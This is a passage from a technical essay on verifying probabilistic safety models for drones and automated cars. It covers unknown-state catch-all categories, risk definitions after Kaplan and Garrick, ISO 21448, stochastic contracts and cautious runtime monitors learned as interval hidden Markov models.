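One remedy is to repeat the check before the drone uses each update. The check is trivial here but could be slow for a large POMDP, and designers would have to decide what the drone does if a check fails in mid-flight. Alternatively, engineers can verify a range of models in advance. The requirement holds for every fault probability up to about 0.00138, so updates that stay below that need no new check. If the estimated probability is higher, the drone should end its mission rather than reject the update, because rejecting it would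 keep the proof valid for the model without making the drone any safer. These ranges don't cover newly added states, because nobody has calculated the probability of loss from them.

Verifying the real system is also a separate problem. A frozen model of the two-computer system could meet every requirement while the shared software bug kept producing wrong commands, because the model does not include the bug. "Verifying the model" can mean showing either that the model meets a requirement or that it matches the system. A calculation within the model can show only the first.

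The same limitation applies to the policy. The methods of Kaelbling and colleagues start from a complete and correct model. The methods in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman), which Madni's chapter cites for solving POMDPs, also need a complete model. Flexible contracts have hidden states because designers don't have a complete model, so a policy that is optimal in their model may work poorly on the drone.

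### The best reply

Proponents can answer that invariant contracts don't verify the real system either. The proof that the car stops a metre short of an obstacle assumes that the sensor and the brake meet their contracts, and only testing can show whether they do. When that assumption is false, the invariant contract doesn't restrict the car, while a flexible contract still provides a probability and an action. Flexible contracts would then help where invariant ones fail, without losing anything where invariant ones work.

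D'Ambrosio and colleagues add tests in simulated scenarios to check whether the model in a resilience contract matches the world closely enough. Verification covers known scenarios, and validation covers unknown ones. They would analyze the model formally, use simulation to look for differences between the model and the car, and reduce those differences through training.

This is a good defence of the weaker claim that flexible contracts allow some verification. The comparison with invariant contracts is less convincing once those contracts include the fallback rule, because they then specify an action for unlisted conditions. The comparison is also fair only if the flexible contract keeps its invariant part as hard limits. Otherwise, some guarantees are lost even where the assumptions hold.

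Simulation also has limits. The "unknown" scenarios that D'Ambrosio and colleagues describe, such as a child running into the road, a rockslide and broken traffic lights, are rare conditions that someone has already listed. A simulator can still reveal unexpected combinations of listed conditions. Their adaptive cruise control example has five inputs and 6,048 combinations of values, and 169 tests are enough to cover every pair of values. Those tests could miss a failure that requires three particular values together, and even testing every combination would miss a failure that depends on something outside the five inputs.

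The reply works best if engineers freeze and verify the model, fly the drone, then retrain the model on the ground and verify it again before the next flight. This gives up learning during the mission, which was a large part of the original appeal. The drone can still update its belief in flight, because doing so doesn't alter the model. A drone with a verified model and a catch-all state could recognise an unfamiliar condition after two odd readings and return to base, but it couldn't learn more about that condition until engineers retrained the model.

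## Defining risk when the state is unknown

A drone that detects an unfamiliar condition must still decide whether the danger justifies abandoning its mission. That decision requires a measure of risk, and the usual measures assume that someone can identify what might go wrong.

### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

A standard definition comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. The answers for each scenario form a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

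$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

Here $s_i$ describes a scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ is the damage it does. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor loss. A one in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 units has the same expected loss as the certainty of losing one unit, but only the first could ruin the operator. They prefer a curve that gives the probability of losing at least each amount. A Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis also mentions a simpler definition, the probability that a system fails within a given time. Engineers use a similar measure for learned models, the probability of violating a specification within a horizon.

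Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from uncertainty. An heir who will receive either one or two million dollars faces uncertainty but no risk, because neither outcome is a loss. They also hold that risk depends on what the observer knows. A Los Angeles man who did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have said that reaching into it was perfectly safe. Similarly, the monitor in the two-computer system would indicate no danger when a shared software bug makes both computers agree on the wrong command.

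### The "other" category

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US analysis of nuclear accidents, objected that its list of scenarios was finite while the real list is infinite. They would not trust the result, however careful the analysts were, because they worried about scenarios nobody had thought of.

Kaplan and Garrick accept that the list of scenarios is incomplete, but not that nobody should therefore build reactors. They argue that any alternative to a reactor also needs a risk analysis with an incomplete list, so incompleteness alone cannot favour one option over another. However, some lists are more incomplete than others. People have presumably discovered more of the ways a type of power station can fail if it has operated for decades than if it is new.

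Kaplan and Garrick's other answer is to add a category $s_{N+1}$, "other", for every scenario not on the list. The list is then logically complete, and the analyst can ask what probability to assign to this category. They note that analysts always have some evidence about it, because any scenario that had already occurred would be on the list. If scenarios in the category occur with frequency $\varphi$ per year, the probability of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\varphi T}$. Updating on this evidence with Bayes' theorem therefore lowers the probability of high frequencies as the record gets longer.

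Suppose an analyst considers event frequencies of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per year equally likely, which gives an average of 0.0037. After 500 years of plant operation without an occurrence, the average falls to about 0.0005, because an event with a frequency of 0.01 would almost certainly have occurred by then. A second analyst starts from 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001. Her average only falls from 0.000037 to 0.000036, because 500 years is too short to distinguish between such low frequencies. The two analysts therefore still disagree by a factor of about 14.

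The count of zero is also less informative than it looks, because Kaplan and Garrick's definition of the category guarantees it. Whenever an unlisted scenario occurs, analysts add it to the list, and the count for "other" returns to zero. If the plants had had five surprises in those 500 years and analysts had added them all to the list, the count would still be zero, even though a rate of one surprise per century is surely relevant to how soon the next will come.

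Kaplan and Garrick give the new category a consequence, $x_{N+1}$, but no method for estimating it. The catch-all state H1 therefore has a label and a probability, but no description or estimated consequence. A belief of 0.13 in H1 is the probability that the system is in an unlisted condition now, not the probability that harm will follow. To assess the risk, an engineer would also need to know how likely the condition is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and both can depend on what the system does next.

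### Sound, failed and risky

Madni's chapter in Wade and colleagues defines risk without the missing terms. A system is "sound" if it is in a known good state, "failed" if it is in a known failed state, and "risky" if it is in an unknown state or one nobody designed for. Suppose the belief is 0.80 in S1 (everything works), 0.05 in S2 (one computer has failed but the system runs), 0.02 in S3 (the system has failed) and 0.13 in H1.

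| Measure | States counted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | S1, S2 | 0.85 |
| Failed | S3 | 0.02 |
| Risky | H1 | 0.13 |
| Reliability as "in S1 or S2" | S1, S2 | 0.85 |
| Reliability as "not in S3" | S1, S2, H1 | 0.98 |

The chapter treats the two versions of reliability as equivalent, which was true when the model had only three states, but it doesn't revise the definition after adding H1. If an engineer keeps the "not in S3" version, H1 counts as working in one measure and as risk in another. Availability, which the chapter defines as the share of time not spent in S3, has the same problem.

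If the system works in a fraction $w$ of the cases that H1 covers, the probability that it is working now is $0.85 + 0.13w$. Without information about $w$, the monitor should report the range from 0.85 to 0.98.

The definition of risk is harder to repair because it counts only unlisted conditions. A monitor that was certain the system was in S3 would report zero risk. It would do the same for S2, although S2 in the earlier table leads to failure with probability 0.05 per step. Adding a condition to the list also removes it from the reported risk. If staff trace H1 to a loose connector that always leads to failure, and engineers list that condition, the reported risk drops even though the connector is still loose. Kaplan and Garrick do count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road can avoid it, but this helps only if the driver steers around the hole. The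 0.13 is useful as the probability that the system is in an unlisted condition, which is only one input to risk.

Adding losses shows how much is missing. Let S1 and S2 cost nothing, S3 cost 100 units and H1 cost $x$. The expected loss from carrying on is

$$0.02 \times 100 + 0.13x = 2 + 0.13x.$$

Kaplan and Garrick warn against this kind of average, but POMDP policies are chosen by comparing such averages. If $x$ can range from 0 to 1,000, the expected loss can range from 2 to 132 with no change in the belief. Suppose that stopping causes a loss of 10 units and prevents all other losses. Stopping is then better if $x$ is more than about 62, so the decision depends on $x$, which isn't part of the belief.

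### Does this risk have a value?

One could say that $x$ is simply hard to estimate. A more radical argument is that the risk of H1 has no well-defined value at all:

1. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.
2. H1 stands for many conditions of differing severity, and nobody has listed them, so H1 has no severity of its own.
3. Updating the belief in H1 requires the probability of each observation in H1, which also depends on the unlisted conditions.
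4. Estimating how often H1 occurs requires a reference class, meaning a set of comparable cases, and nobody can say what an unknown condition is comparable to.
5. So the risk of H1 has no well-defined value.

Philosophers of science know the third premise as the problem of the catch-all hypothesis. If the unlisted conditions were $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and condition $c_k$ made up a share $w_k$ of the system's time in H1, the emission probability would be roughly

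$$P(o \mid H1) = \sum_k w_k\, P(o \mid c_k).$$

Nobody knows any of the terms on the right-hand side. The methods that assign emission probabilities to H1, such as spreading them evenly over a range or doubling the normal variance, replace this sum with an assumption.

The assumption can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose the belief of 0.13 came from assigning the latest reading a probability of 0.1 in H1, and that H1 carries a loss of 1,000. If engineers had chosen 0.01 instead, the belief would be 0.015 and the expected loss about 17. If they had chosen 0.5, the belief would be 0.43 and the expected loss about 429. The relative probabilities of the listed states don't depend on this choice, and S1 remains 16 times as probable as S2. The monitor can therefore rank the listed states, but it can't reliably determine whether any of them is correct.

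The fourth premise also applies to Kaplan and Garrick's method, because it combines one plant's record with the records of plants the analyst considers similar. Suppose a fleet of drones met unlisted conditions on 3 of its 1,000 flights, and 2 of those 3 were among its 20 flights in the Arctic. The estimate for the next Arctic flight could be 0.3 per cent, based on all flights, or 10 per cent, based on the Arctic flights alone. For a listed hazard such as icing, engineers would use the Arctic flights because they know that temperature matters, but they don't know which features of a flight matter for an unlisted hazard.

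Kaplan and Garrick would reject the conclusion. They hold that a probability expresses a state of knowledge, so an analyst should use one when data are lacking, and two rational people with the same information must assign the same probability. The first claim seems right, since an engineer can always give a number. The second is doubtful here, because the two analysts with 500 years of data could agree about every fact on record and still have no rule for choosing between their starting assumptions.

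The argument's claim about severity is also too strong. Whatever the cause, the loss is limited by what is exposed to harm. A two-kilogram drone above an empty field can destroy little except itself, while the same drone above a crowd could kill someone. A weaker conclusion is defensible, namely that the model and the data do not determine the risk of H1 but may confine it to a range, which is sometimes narrow enough to make a decision.

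### Estimating how often something new turns up

One reply to the argument is to estimate the total probability of everything unseen, without describing any of it. Alan Turing devised a way to do this during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. After $n$ observations, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next one will be of a new type is

$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = \frac{N_1}{n},$$

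where $N_1$ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose a drone fleet's maintenance staff have investigated 1,000 disturbances and sorted them into 25 types. Eight types have occurred once, five have occurred twice, and the other twelve account for the remaining 982. The estimated probability that the next disturbance will be of a new type is 8/1,000, or 0.8 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. This works because any past disturbance, had it come last, would have been new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the record, and that is true of eight of the 1,000.

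This uses the record of past surprises, which the "other" category discards. It also responds to that record, unlike the simplified infinite hidden Markov model. With $\alpha = 1$, that model gives about a 0.1 per cent chance of a new type after 1,000 disturbances, whether they belonged to 2 types or 200.

The estimate assumes that disturbances occur independently and that their probabilities stay the same. A software update, a new climate or an ageing fleet can each break this assumption. The estimate also depends on how staff classify disturbances. If they treated 40 bit flips at different memory addresses as 40 separate types, the estimate would rise from 0.8 to 4.8 per cent. The record also omits any condition that nobody notices, such as the shared software bug.

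Even a good estimate gives only the frequency of new conditions. The monitor still needs a way to interpret a strange reading and to predict the loss from a new condition. Engineers could estimate that loss from the first occurrence of each known type. If those 25 first occurrences caused a total loss of 220 units, the average is 8.8, far below the 62 at which stopping becomes worthwhile. But two more types that caused losses of 1,000 units each would raise the average to 82 and reverse the decision. Because a few rare cases can change the average this much, a low average is weak support for continuing to operate.

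When a replacement sensor uses a slightly different message format, the new format adds one to the number of types seen once, until it occurs again. Counting it is correct for forecasting how many investigations the fleet will need, but the format adds no danger, so the estimate is not a measure of risk.

An adversary causes a more serious failure. Because the adversary chooses when to create a new condition, such conditions don't occur with fixed probabilities. The estimate could be 0.8 per cent the day before an attack, and it would stay there until the adversary created the new condition.

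### Assuming the worst

Engineers could instead assign H1 the worst plausible loss. If that loss is 1,000 units, continuing in the example has an expected loss of 132, so the system stops. It would stop whenever the belief in H1 exceeded about 1 per cent. In the earlier worked example, the belief settles at about 1 per cent when no reading favours H1, so this rule would always keep the system close to stopping.

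The new sensor format would stop the system every time, at least until somebody added it to the list. An adversary could therefore end the mission with any unfamiliar signal, though this would do little to help one who wants the drone to crash, since the drone stops. A hundred such signals would cause the operator a total loss of 1,000 units, the same as the disaster the rule is meant to prevent.

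The rule is also inconsistent if it applies the worst case only to carrying on. The unknown condition might be a faulty altimeter, which would make landing dangerous. If the worst loss in H1 is 1,000 units whatever the drone does, stopping has an expected loss of 10 + 130 = 140, against 132 for carrying on, so the worst-case rule now favours carrying on. Kaplan and Garrick's first reply to their critics, that the unlisted scenarios affect every option, applies here. To justify stopping, engineers need a reason to think that the fallback is less exposed to unknown conditions, for example because it uses fewer sensors and much simpler software.

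### Deciding without a number

The remaining option is to act because the state is unknown, without assigning a value to that uncertainty. Under the operating rules for H1 in Madni's chapter, the system already does this. It watches H1 for a set period and then calls maintenance staff, and no step depends on how large the loss might be.

Engineers can defend such a rule with the break-even figure because they only have to judge whether the loss from H1 would exceed 62 units, not estimate its exact size. The loss obviously could exceed that above a crowd, but probably couldn't if the drone is cheap and flying above an empty field.

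A critic might answer that the rule implies a bound on $x$ anyway. By stopping when the penalty for stopping is 10, the drone acts as if $x$ is above 62. If it carries on in the same surroundings, with the same belief, when the penalty is only 5, it acts as if $x$ is below 23. The two rules can't both be right, but the conflict is visible only after working out what each one implies. Engineers should therefore calculate the break-even value of $x$ for every rule and check that some value satisfies all of them, though this doesn't show that they need a precise value for $x$.

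For the new sensor format, this approach requires one wait and one investigation, after which the format becomes a listed state. The approach works less well against an opponent who knows the rule. If a strange signal always sends the drone home along the same route, the opponent can wait for it there. Requiring a different kind of sensor to confirm the signal would make such an ambush harder. An opponent who imitates normal readings defeats all three replies, because the belief in H1 never rises.

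Acting on break-even figures seems the best of the three approaches for a decision about one drone. It requires no more precision than the decision needs, and it makes explicit the judgement that the other two leave implicit in an average or a worst case. Good-Turing estimation is better suited to planning, such as deciding how many investigators to employ.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

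Carmakers face the same problem when they apply ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or its specification is inadequate, for instance when an emergency braking system misclassifies a road sign as a car. ISO (2022) defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is nearly the same as Kaplan and Garrick's definition.

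The specification that the standard replaced, ISO (2019), divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers move a scenario from Area 2 to Area 1 by improving the car or restricting its use. They look for Area 3 scenarios through testing and analysis, and each one they find moves to Area 2. Under the 2019 specification, engineers should shrink Area 3 as far as they can "with an acceptable level of effort", but there is no target size.

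It mentions Area 4 only for completeness. That is reasonable during development, because a harmless scenario that nobody thought of requires no work. In operation, however, a monitor can't classify an unfamiliar scenario as Area 3 or Area 4. H1 covers both areas, as does the "risky" measure in Madni's chapter.

Shrinking Area 3 doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that in the 2022 standard, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Engineers could find 99 of 100 unknown hazardous scenarios and still leave most of the risk if the last one happens every day. The standard therefore also calls for evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this residual risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready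 for SOTIF?* (2023).

Tests that count bad outcomes regardless of cause can measure the effect of scenarios that nobody can name. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk over all driving. They analyse the standard's example for emergency braking, in which the system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and cause a million such collisions (invented figures), the limit is one needless braking per 600,000 kilometres. Needless braking in an unlisted scenario counts towards this limit too. Showing that a car meets the limit takes a great deal of driving, and the statistics of failure-free testing determine how much. Betschinske and colleagues found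 no alternative that could fully replace tests on real roads.

This avoids the gaps in the argument about H1, because the fleet's actual driving is the reference class and nobody has to list the causes. However, an average doesn't help much when a monitor has to act immediately. Suppose cars drive 0.1 per cent of their distance in unlisted conditions but have half of their accidents there. A kilometre in those conditions is then 500 times as dangerous as the average kilometre, but the average gives no warning when a car enters them.

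Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, work in the other direction and build up the risk from individual chains of events. In one of their examples, the truck ahead has plates of ice on its roof (the triggering condition, $T$), the automated car doesn't increase its distance (the hazardous behaviour, $B$), a plate begins to fall (the hazardous event, $E$) and hits the car, injuring someone (the harm, $H$). Adding up all the chains gives an upper bound:

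$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(H \mid E,B,T).$$

Putze and colleagues state that this bound holds on the condition that harm occurs only through identified chains. This condition excludes Area 3. To include it, an engineer would have to add the probability of harm through an unidentified chain. If the identified chains add up to one injury in ten million hours and the limit is one in a million, the car passes only if unidentified chains contribute less than nine in ten million, and the formula can't show whether they do.

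They also find that the standard defines a hazard in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which it never defines, and that its diagrams explain this behaviour partly through hazards. The clauses they examined do not require anyone to express risk as a number. However, one rule they describe would be useful for unlisted conditions. Engineers may treat the severity of an identified hazard as zero only if they can document the evidence. Applied to H1, this rule would place the burden of proof on whoever says the condition is harmless.

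Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, object that the standard doesn't explain how to set a numerical limit on the unknown triggering conditions that may remain. A limit on accidents, like the one for needless braking, doesn't fill this gap, because it restricts the harm and not the number of unknown conditions. Since safety depends on the harm, the gap may be less serious than it sounds for a simple function that engineers can test on enough roads. It is more serious for a fully automated car, because Betschinske and colleagues note that the same calculation would require an infeasible amount of driving.

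The ISO standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, and refers attacks on a vehicle's security to a separate standard. But an excluded hazard can closely resemble an included one. The 2019 specification discusses road paintings that look like a child running into traffic, which some places use to make drivers slow down. A car's vision system may brake for the painting, and ISO suggests checking with radar or with optical flow, the way that points in the image move as the car approaches. The same checks would help if a prankster painted the same picture to stop cars. Engineers can count the official paintings to estimate how often cars will meet one, but it is harder to make that estimate for pranks because a prankster can add a painting at any time.

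### Uncertainty that remains after development

Burton and McDermid use the term "ontological uncertainty" for cases where a model completely lacks something relevant. The system doesn't detect this uncertainty, so resolving it takes measures from outside the system. A catch-all state helps with part of this, since a condition that produces strange readings will at least raise the belief in H1. The shared software bug remains a fully ontological uncertainty. Burton and McDermid conclude that engineers should build systems that can absorb unforeseen events as well as withstand foreseen ones.

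Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that uncertainty about the open world can never be eliminated, with or without AI in the car. They propose describing doubt about a safety claim as residual risk, using the ISO 31000 definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That definition is broader than the one in ISO 21448 and could apply even to the heir waiting to learn the size of a fortune. Under ISO 21448, doubt counts as risk only to the extent that it could lead to harm, so equating doubt with risk repeats the mistake in the "risky" measure.

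Their practical advice doesn't depend on the definition. Manufacturers should monitor cars in use, reassess the risk when evidence contradicts an assumption made during development, and in severe cases ground the fleet until they have fixed the problem. Grounding the fleet is a fallback for thousands of cars at once, so the break-even calculation is the same as for a single drone, except that the manufacturer loses much more by stopping.

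*Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, describes an "inherent risk" in road traffic that engineers can treat but not eliminate. It says that accepting this risk has helped to overcome unrealistic expectations such as "vision zero", the aim of no road deaths. Accepting that some risk will remain doesn't settle how much is tolerable. Kaplan and Garrick argue that a risk is acceptable only as part of the option with the best mix of costs, benefits and risks. Options are harder to compare when the risk analysis doesn't list every condition, and *CUBICS* (2026) reports that methods for assessing individual driving scenarios still have difficulty with rare and unknown ones.

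Dividing unknown states into types makes some of them easier to assess. *Automated vehicles* (2026) classifies the reasons an automated car might have to abandon its journey and stop in a low-risk state. Its "unexpected" reasons include hazards that designers could have foreseen but didn't consider, hazards they considered that prove more extreme than they assumed, and combinations of events that nobody could have imagined. If rain is heavier than the design allowed for, engineers can extrapolate the severity from lighter rain, and the monitor can use a rain sensor to detect that the limit has been passed. A hazard that designers overlooked may already have been recorded in other vehicles, which provides a reference class. The argument that the risk has no well-defined value applies fully only to the unimagined combinations, which the monitor has no comparable sensor to detect.

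## What can be guaranteed when part of the model is learned

Nobody can calculate the probability of harm from conditions that nobody has imagined, but engineers can prove guarantees for the part of a system that a model describes, even when some of the model's parameters are estimated from data. These guarantees are probabilistic, and each one depends on the model being of the right kind.

### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

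A stochastic contract is an invariant contract with a probability attached. It consists of an assumption $A$, a guarantee $G$ and a number $p$. A component satisfies it if

$$P(G \mid A) \ge p$$

in every environment that satisfies $A$. For example, the car's distance sensor might keep its error below two metres with probability 0.999 whenever visibility is at least 50 metres.

Flexible and stochastic contracts both contain probabilities, but only a stochastic contract has a guarantee that a system can violate. It keeps both the assumption and the guarantee, but requires the guarantee to hold only with probability at least $p$. An engineer can still reject a design that falls short of $p$. However, a stochastic contract doesn't help a system choose an action.

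The conditional probability $P(G \mid A)$ in the definition is easy to confuse with the probability that "if $A$, then $G$" is true. Suppose visibility reaches 50 metres ($A$) on 10 per cent of drives, and the sensor fails to meet its guarantee ($G$) on half of those. "If $A$, then $G$" is true on 95 per cent of drives, mostly because $A$ is false, but $P(G \mid A)$ is only 0.5.

To combine stochastic contracts, engineers can use the union bound: the probability that at least one contract is violated is no more than the sum of the probabilities that each is violated. If the sensor and the brake each have $p = 0.999$, the car stops a metre short of an obstacle with probability at least 0.998 when visibility is at least 50 metres. The definition requires $p$ to hold in every environment that satisfies $A$ because, if the brake's 0.999 were only an average over all conditions, the brake might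 do worse in the conditions that the car's contract covers.

For $n$ components the guaranteed probability is

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

With 100 components at 0.99 each, this bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is exact if each component fails on a different 1 per cent of flights, because every flight then has a failure. If failures were independent, 37 per cent of flights would have none, but engineers would have to justify assuming independence, and the software bug shared by two computers shows how that assumption can fail. With 100 components at 0.9999 each, the guarantee is 0.99, and assuming independence would hardly change it.

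The same sum applies over time. If a check runs ten times a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of error each time, the chance of at least one error in an hour could be as high as 3.6 per cent.

### How likely are the assumptions to hold?

If a guarantee holds with probability at least $p$ when its assumption holds, and the assumption holds with probability $q$, then the guarantee holds overall with probability at least $pq$. A monitor therefore needs an estimate of $q$, which usually depends on several assumptions. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) propose a way to estimate it. Engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions and work out which combination of them is enough for safety. For each assumption, they build a monitor that outputs a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the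 assumption holds. They calibrate each monitor on data, so that when it reports 0.8 the assumption holds about 80 per cent of the time. They then combine the confidences with a formula that matches the logical combination of assumptions needed for safety.

When two assumptions must both hold, the natural way to combine their confidences is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried a weighted average, which gives 0.85 with equal weights. That is too high, because the probability that both hold can't exceed that of the less likely assumption, 0.8.

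Multiplying the probabilities that two assumptions hold gives the probability that both hold only if their violations are independent. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, the product is 0.72. A shared cause of violations makes this estimate conservative, contrary to Ruchkin and colleagues, who consider the product conservative unless violations share a cause. For example, if the less common violation happens only when the other does, both assumptions hold with probability 0.80. The product is too high only when the violations occur together less often than they would if they were independent, and even then the true value is at least 0.70 by the union bound. A shared cause is dangerous for redundant parts, where one working part is enough. If two sensors work with probabilities 0.90 and 0.80, at least one works with probability 0.98 if their failures are independent, but with a shared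 cause this could be only 0.90.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the combined confidence predicts actual safety with an average calibration error of at most $e_1 + e_2 + e_3$:

- $e_1$ limits how often the real system stays safe when it behaves in a way the model doesn't include.
- $e_2$ limits how often the modelled system stays safe when its assumptions fail.
- $e_3$ is the combined monitor's own calibration error for the assumptions.

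Unexpected safety counts as an error because confidence in the assumptions is a poor predictor of safety if the system is often safe when they don't hold. An engineer who only wants to avoid overstating safety can drop $e_1$ and $e_2$, because the verification already proves that the system is safe when the assumptions hold.

The method was tested in simulation on a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. Each case assumed that the model's equations described the vehicle, but the hill was sometimes steeper than the verified one, and the underwater vehicle had a 33 per cent chance of a stuck fin. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the product scored 0.78 at predicting whether the car would succeed, against 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle it scored 0.82, against 0.80 and 0.66.

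These scores are good enough for an early warning, a use Ruchkin and colleagues suggest, but not to supply $q$ in a contract that needs 0.999. In both cases, the product overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points on average in the worst range of confidence values.

### Cautious monitors

Calibration treats each monitor as a black box. Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, instead learn a hidden Markov model of the system and calculate the risk from it. Their risk function is the probability of breaking a safety rule $\varphi$ within the next $h$ steps, given the history $\pi$ of true states:

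$$r^h_\varphi(\pi) = P(\varphi \text{ is violated within } h \text{ steps} \mid \pi).$$

This leaves out the severity of the harm, though they note that it would be easy to add.

A monitor doesn't have access to $\pi$. It has only the record of observations, $\tau$. The ideal monitor reports the average risk over all the histories that could have produced the record, weighted by their probabilities:

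$$M^*(\tau) = E[\,r^h_\varphi(\pi) \mid \tau\,].$$

This is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error, but it can be badly wrong on a particular flight. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if it never reports less risk than the ideal one on any record. A monitor that always reports a risk of 1 meets this definition, so they look for the cautious monitor closest to the ideal.

The monitor uses an interval hidden Markov model, which gives each transition probability as a range. It calculates the risk under every ordinary hidden Markov model that fits these ranges and reports the highest. If the true model is one of them, the monitor is cautious, because the risk it reports can't be lower than the true risk.

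Their small example has three states, which I will call normal, harmless and unsafe. The normal state always produces a blue reading, and the other two always produce an orange one. The system moves from normal to unsafe with a probability $p$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise to harmless. From harmless, it stays or returns to normal, each with probability 0.5. It never leaves unsafe. The safety rule is that the system must never be in the unsafe state, and the horizon is one step.

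After a blue reading and then an orange one, the system is in unsafe with probability $p$ and in harmless with probability $1-p$. Harmless carries no risk within one step, since it doesn't lead directly to unsafe. The monitor therefore reports the largest possible $p$, which is 0.30. Extending the example, each further orange reading halves the weight of harmless, because the system would have left that state half the time. After $m$ orange readings the risk is

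$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,0.5^{\,m-1}}.$$

| Orange readings after the blue one | Lowest risk ($p=0.1$) | Risk at $p=0.2$ | Highest risk ($p=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.4, the cautious monitor raises the alarm at the second orange reading, whereas an ordinary hidden Markov model with $p = 0.2$ would raise it only at the third.

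A larger system has too many possible models to try one at a time. Skurka and colleagues make a copy of the states for each reading, keep only the paths that agree with the record, and add two end points, "violation" and "no violation". They treat each choice of probabilities as an action in a Markov decision process, which is a POMDP whose states are visible, and find the choices that make "violation" most likely. Deciding whether the risk exceeds a threshold this way takes polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the record. On one benchmark with 2,161 states, an estimate took about 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for an ordinary hidden Markov model.

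### Learning the ranges

The ranges come from simulated runs in which the learner has access to the true states. It can therefore count transitions directly, without the fractional counts of Baum-Welch. Each possible transition starts with a very wide range, such as 0.01 to 0.99, and a strength $n$, which is the number of observations that the range counts for. If the system makes the transition on $k$ of $N$ visits to a state, each end of the range moves towards the observed frequency:

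$$\text{new end} = \frac{n \times \text{old end} + k}{n + N}.$$

With $n = 10$ and 20 transitions in 100 visits, the range becomes 0.18 to 0.27. When new data are inconsistent with the current range, the method uses a smaller $n$ to give the data more weight.

The ranges stay wide for states that rarely occur. Skurka and colleagues use conformance testing to decide where more data would help. They sample records of observations, calculate the lowest and highest risk for each, and stop once the average gap between the two is below a chosen limit. Until then, they run more simulations from states that could have produced the records with the widest gaps. On one benchmark, this matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling after exploring about two thirds as many states, but on another it made little difference.

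The ranges provably converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit. But the monitor is conservative only if the true values lie inside the current ranges, and the update rule doesn't ensure that. The width of a range shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the sampling error in a frequency shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the example had 2,000 transitions in 10,000 visits, processed in one batch, the range would be 0.1998 to 0.2008. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 0.192 to 0.208, some 16 times as wide. The true value would probably lie outside the learned range, though not by much.

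This may matter less in practice than the calculation suggests, because the monitor uses the worst case for every transition at once, which leaves a margin for error. In most of the experiments, it overestimated the risk almost every time. But anyone who needs a guarantee after a finite number of runs should use confidence intervals for the ranges and add their failure probabilities with the union bound.

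### What the experiments found

Skurka and colleagues compared their monitor with two that learn to predict risk directly from observations, without a model of the system. One was a simple regression, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a margin around each prediction. The benchmarks included an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, a robot watching another robot's position, and the game of snakes and ladders. They ran each method ten times.

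The table gives the share of dangerous cases each monitor missed and the share of safe cases in which it raised a false alarm, averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. The miss rates are high even for the ideal monitor because the average includes thresholds near 1, where almost nothing triggers an alarm. In the "coarse" versions, the learner had no access to some of the system's variables.

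| Benchmark | Rate | Ideal | Interval model | Regression | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, 1,170 states | Missed | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.748 | 0.383 |
| | False alarms | 0.164 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.503 |
| Landing, coarse | Missed | 0.713 | 0.675 | 0.754 | 0.317 |
| | False alarms | 0.167 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 0.591 |
| Snakes and ladders, coarse | Missed | 0.689 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.506 |
| | False alarms | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.493 |

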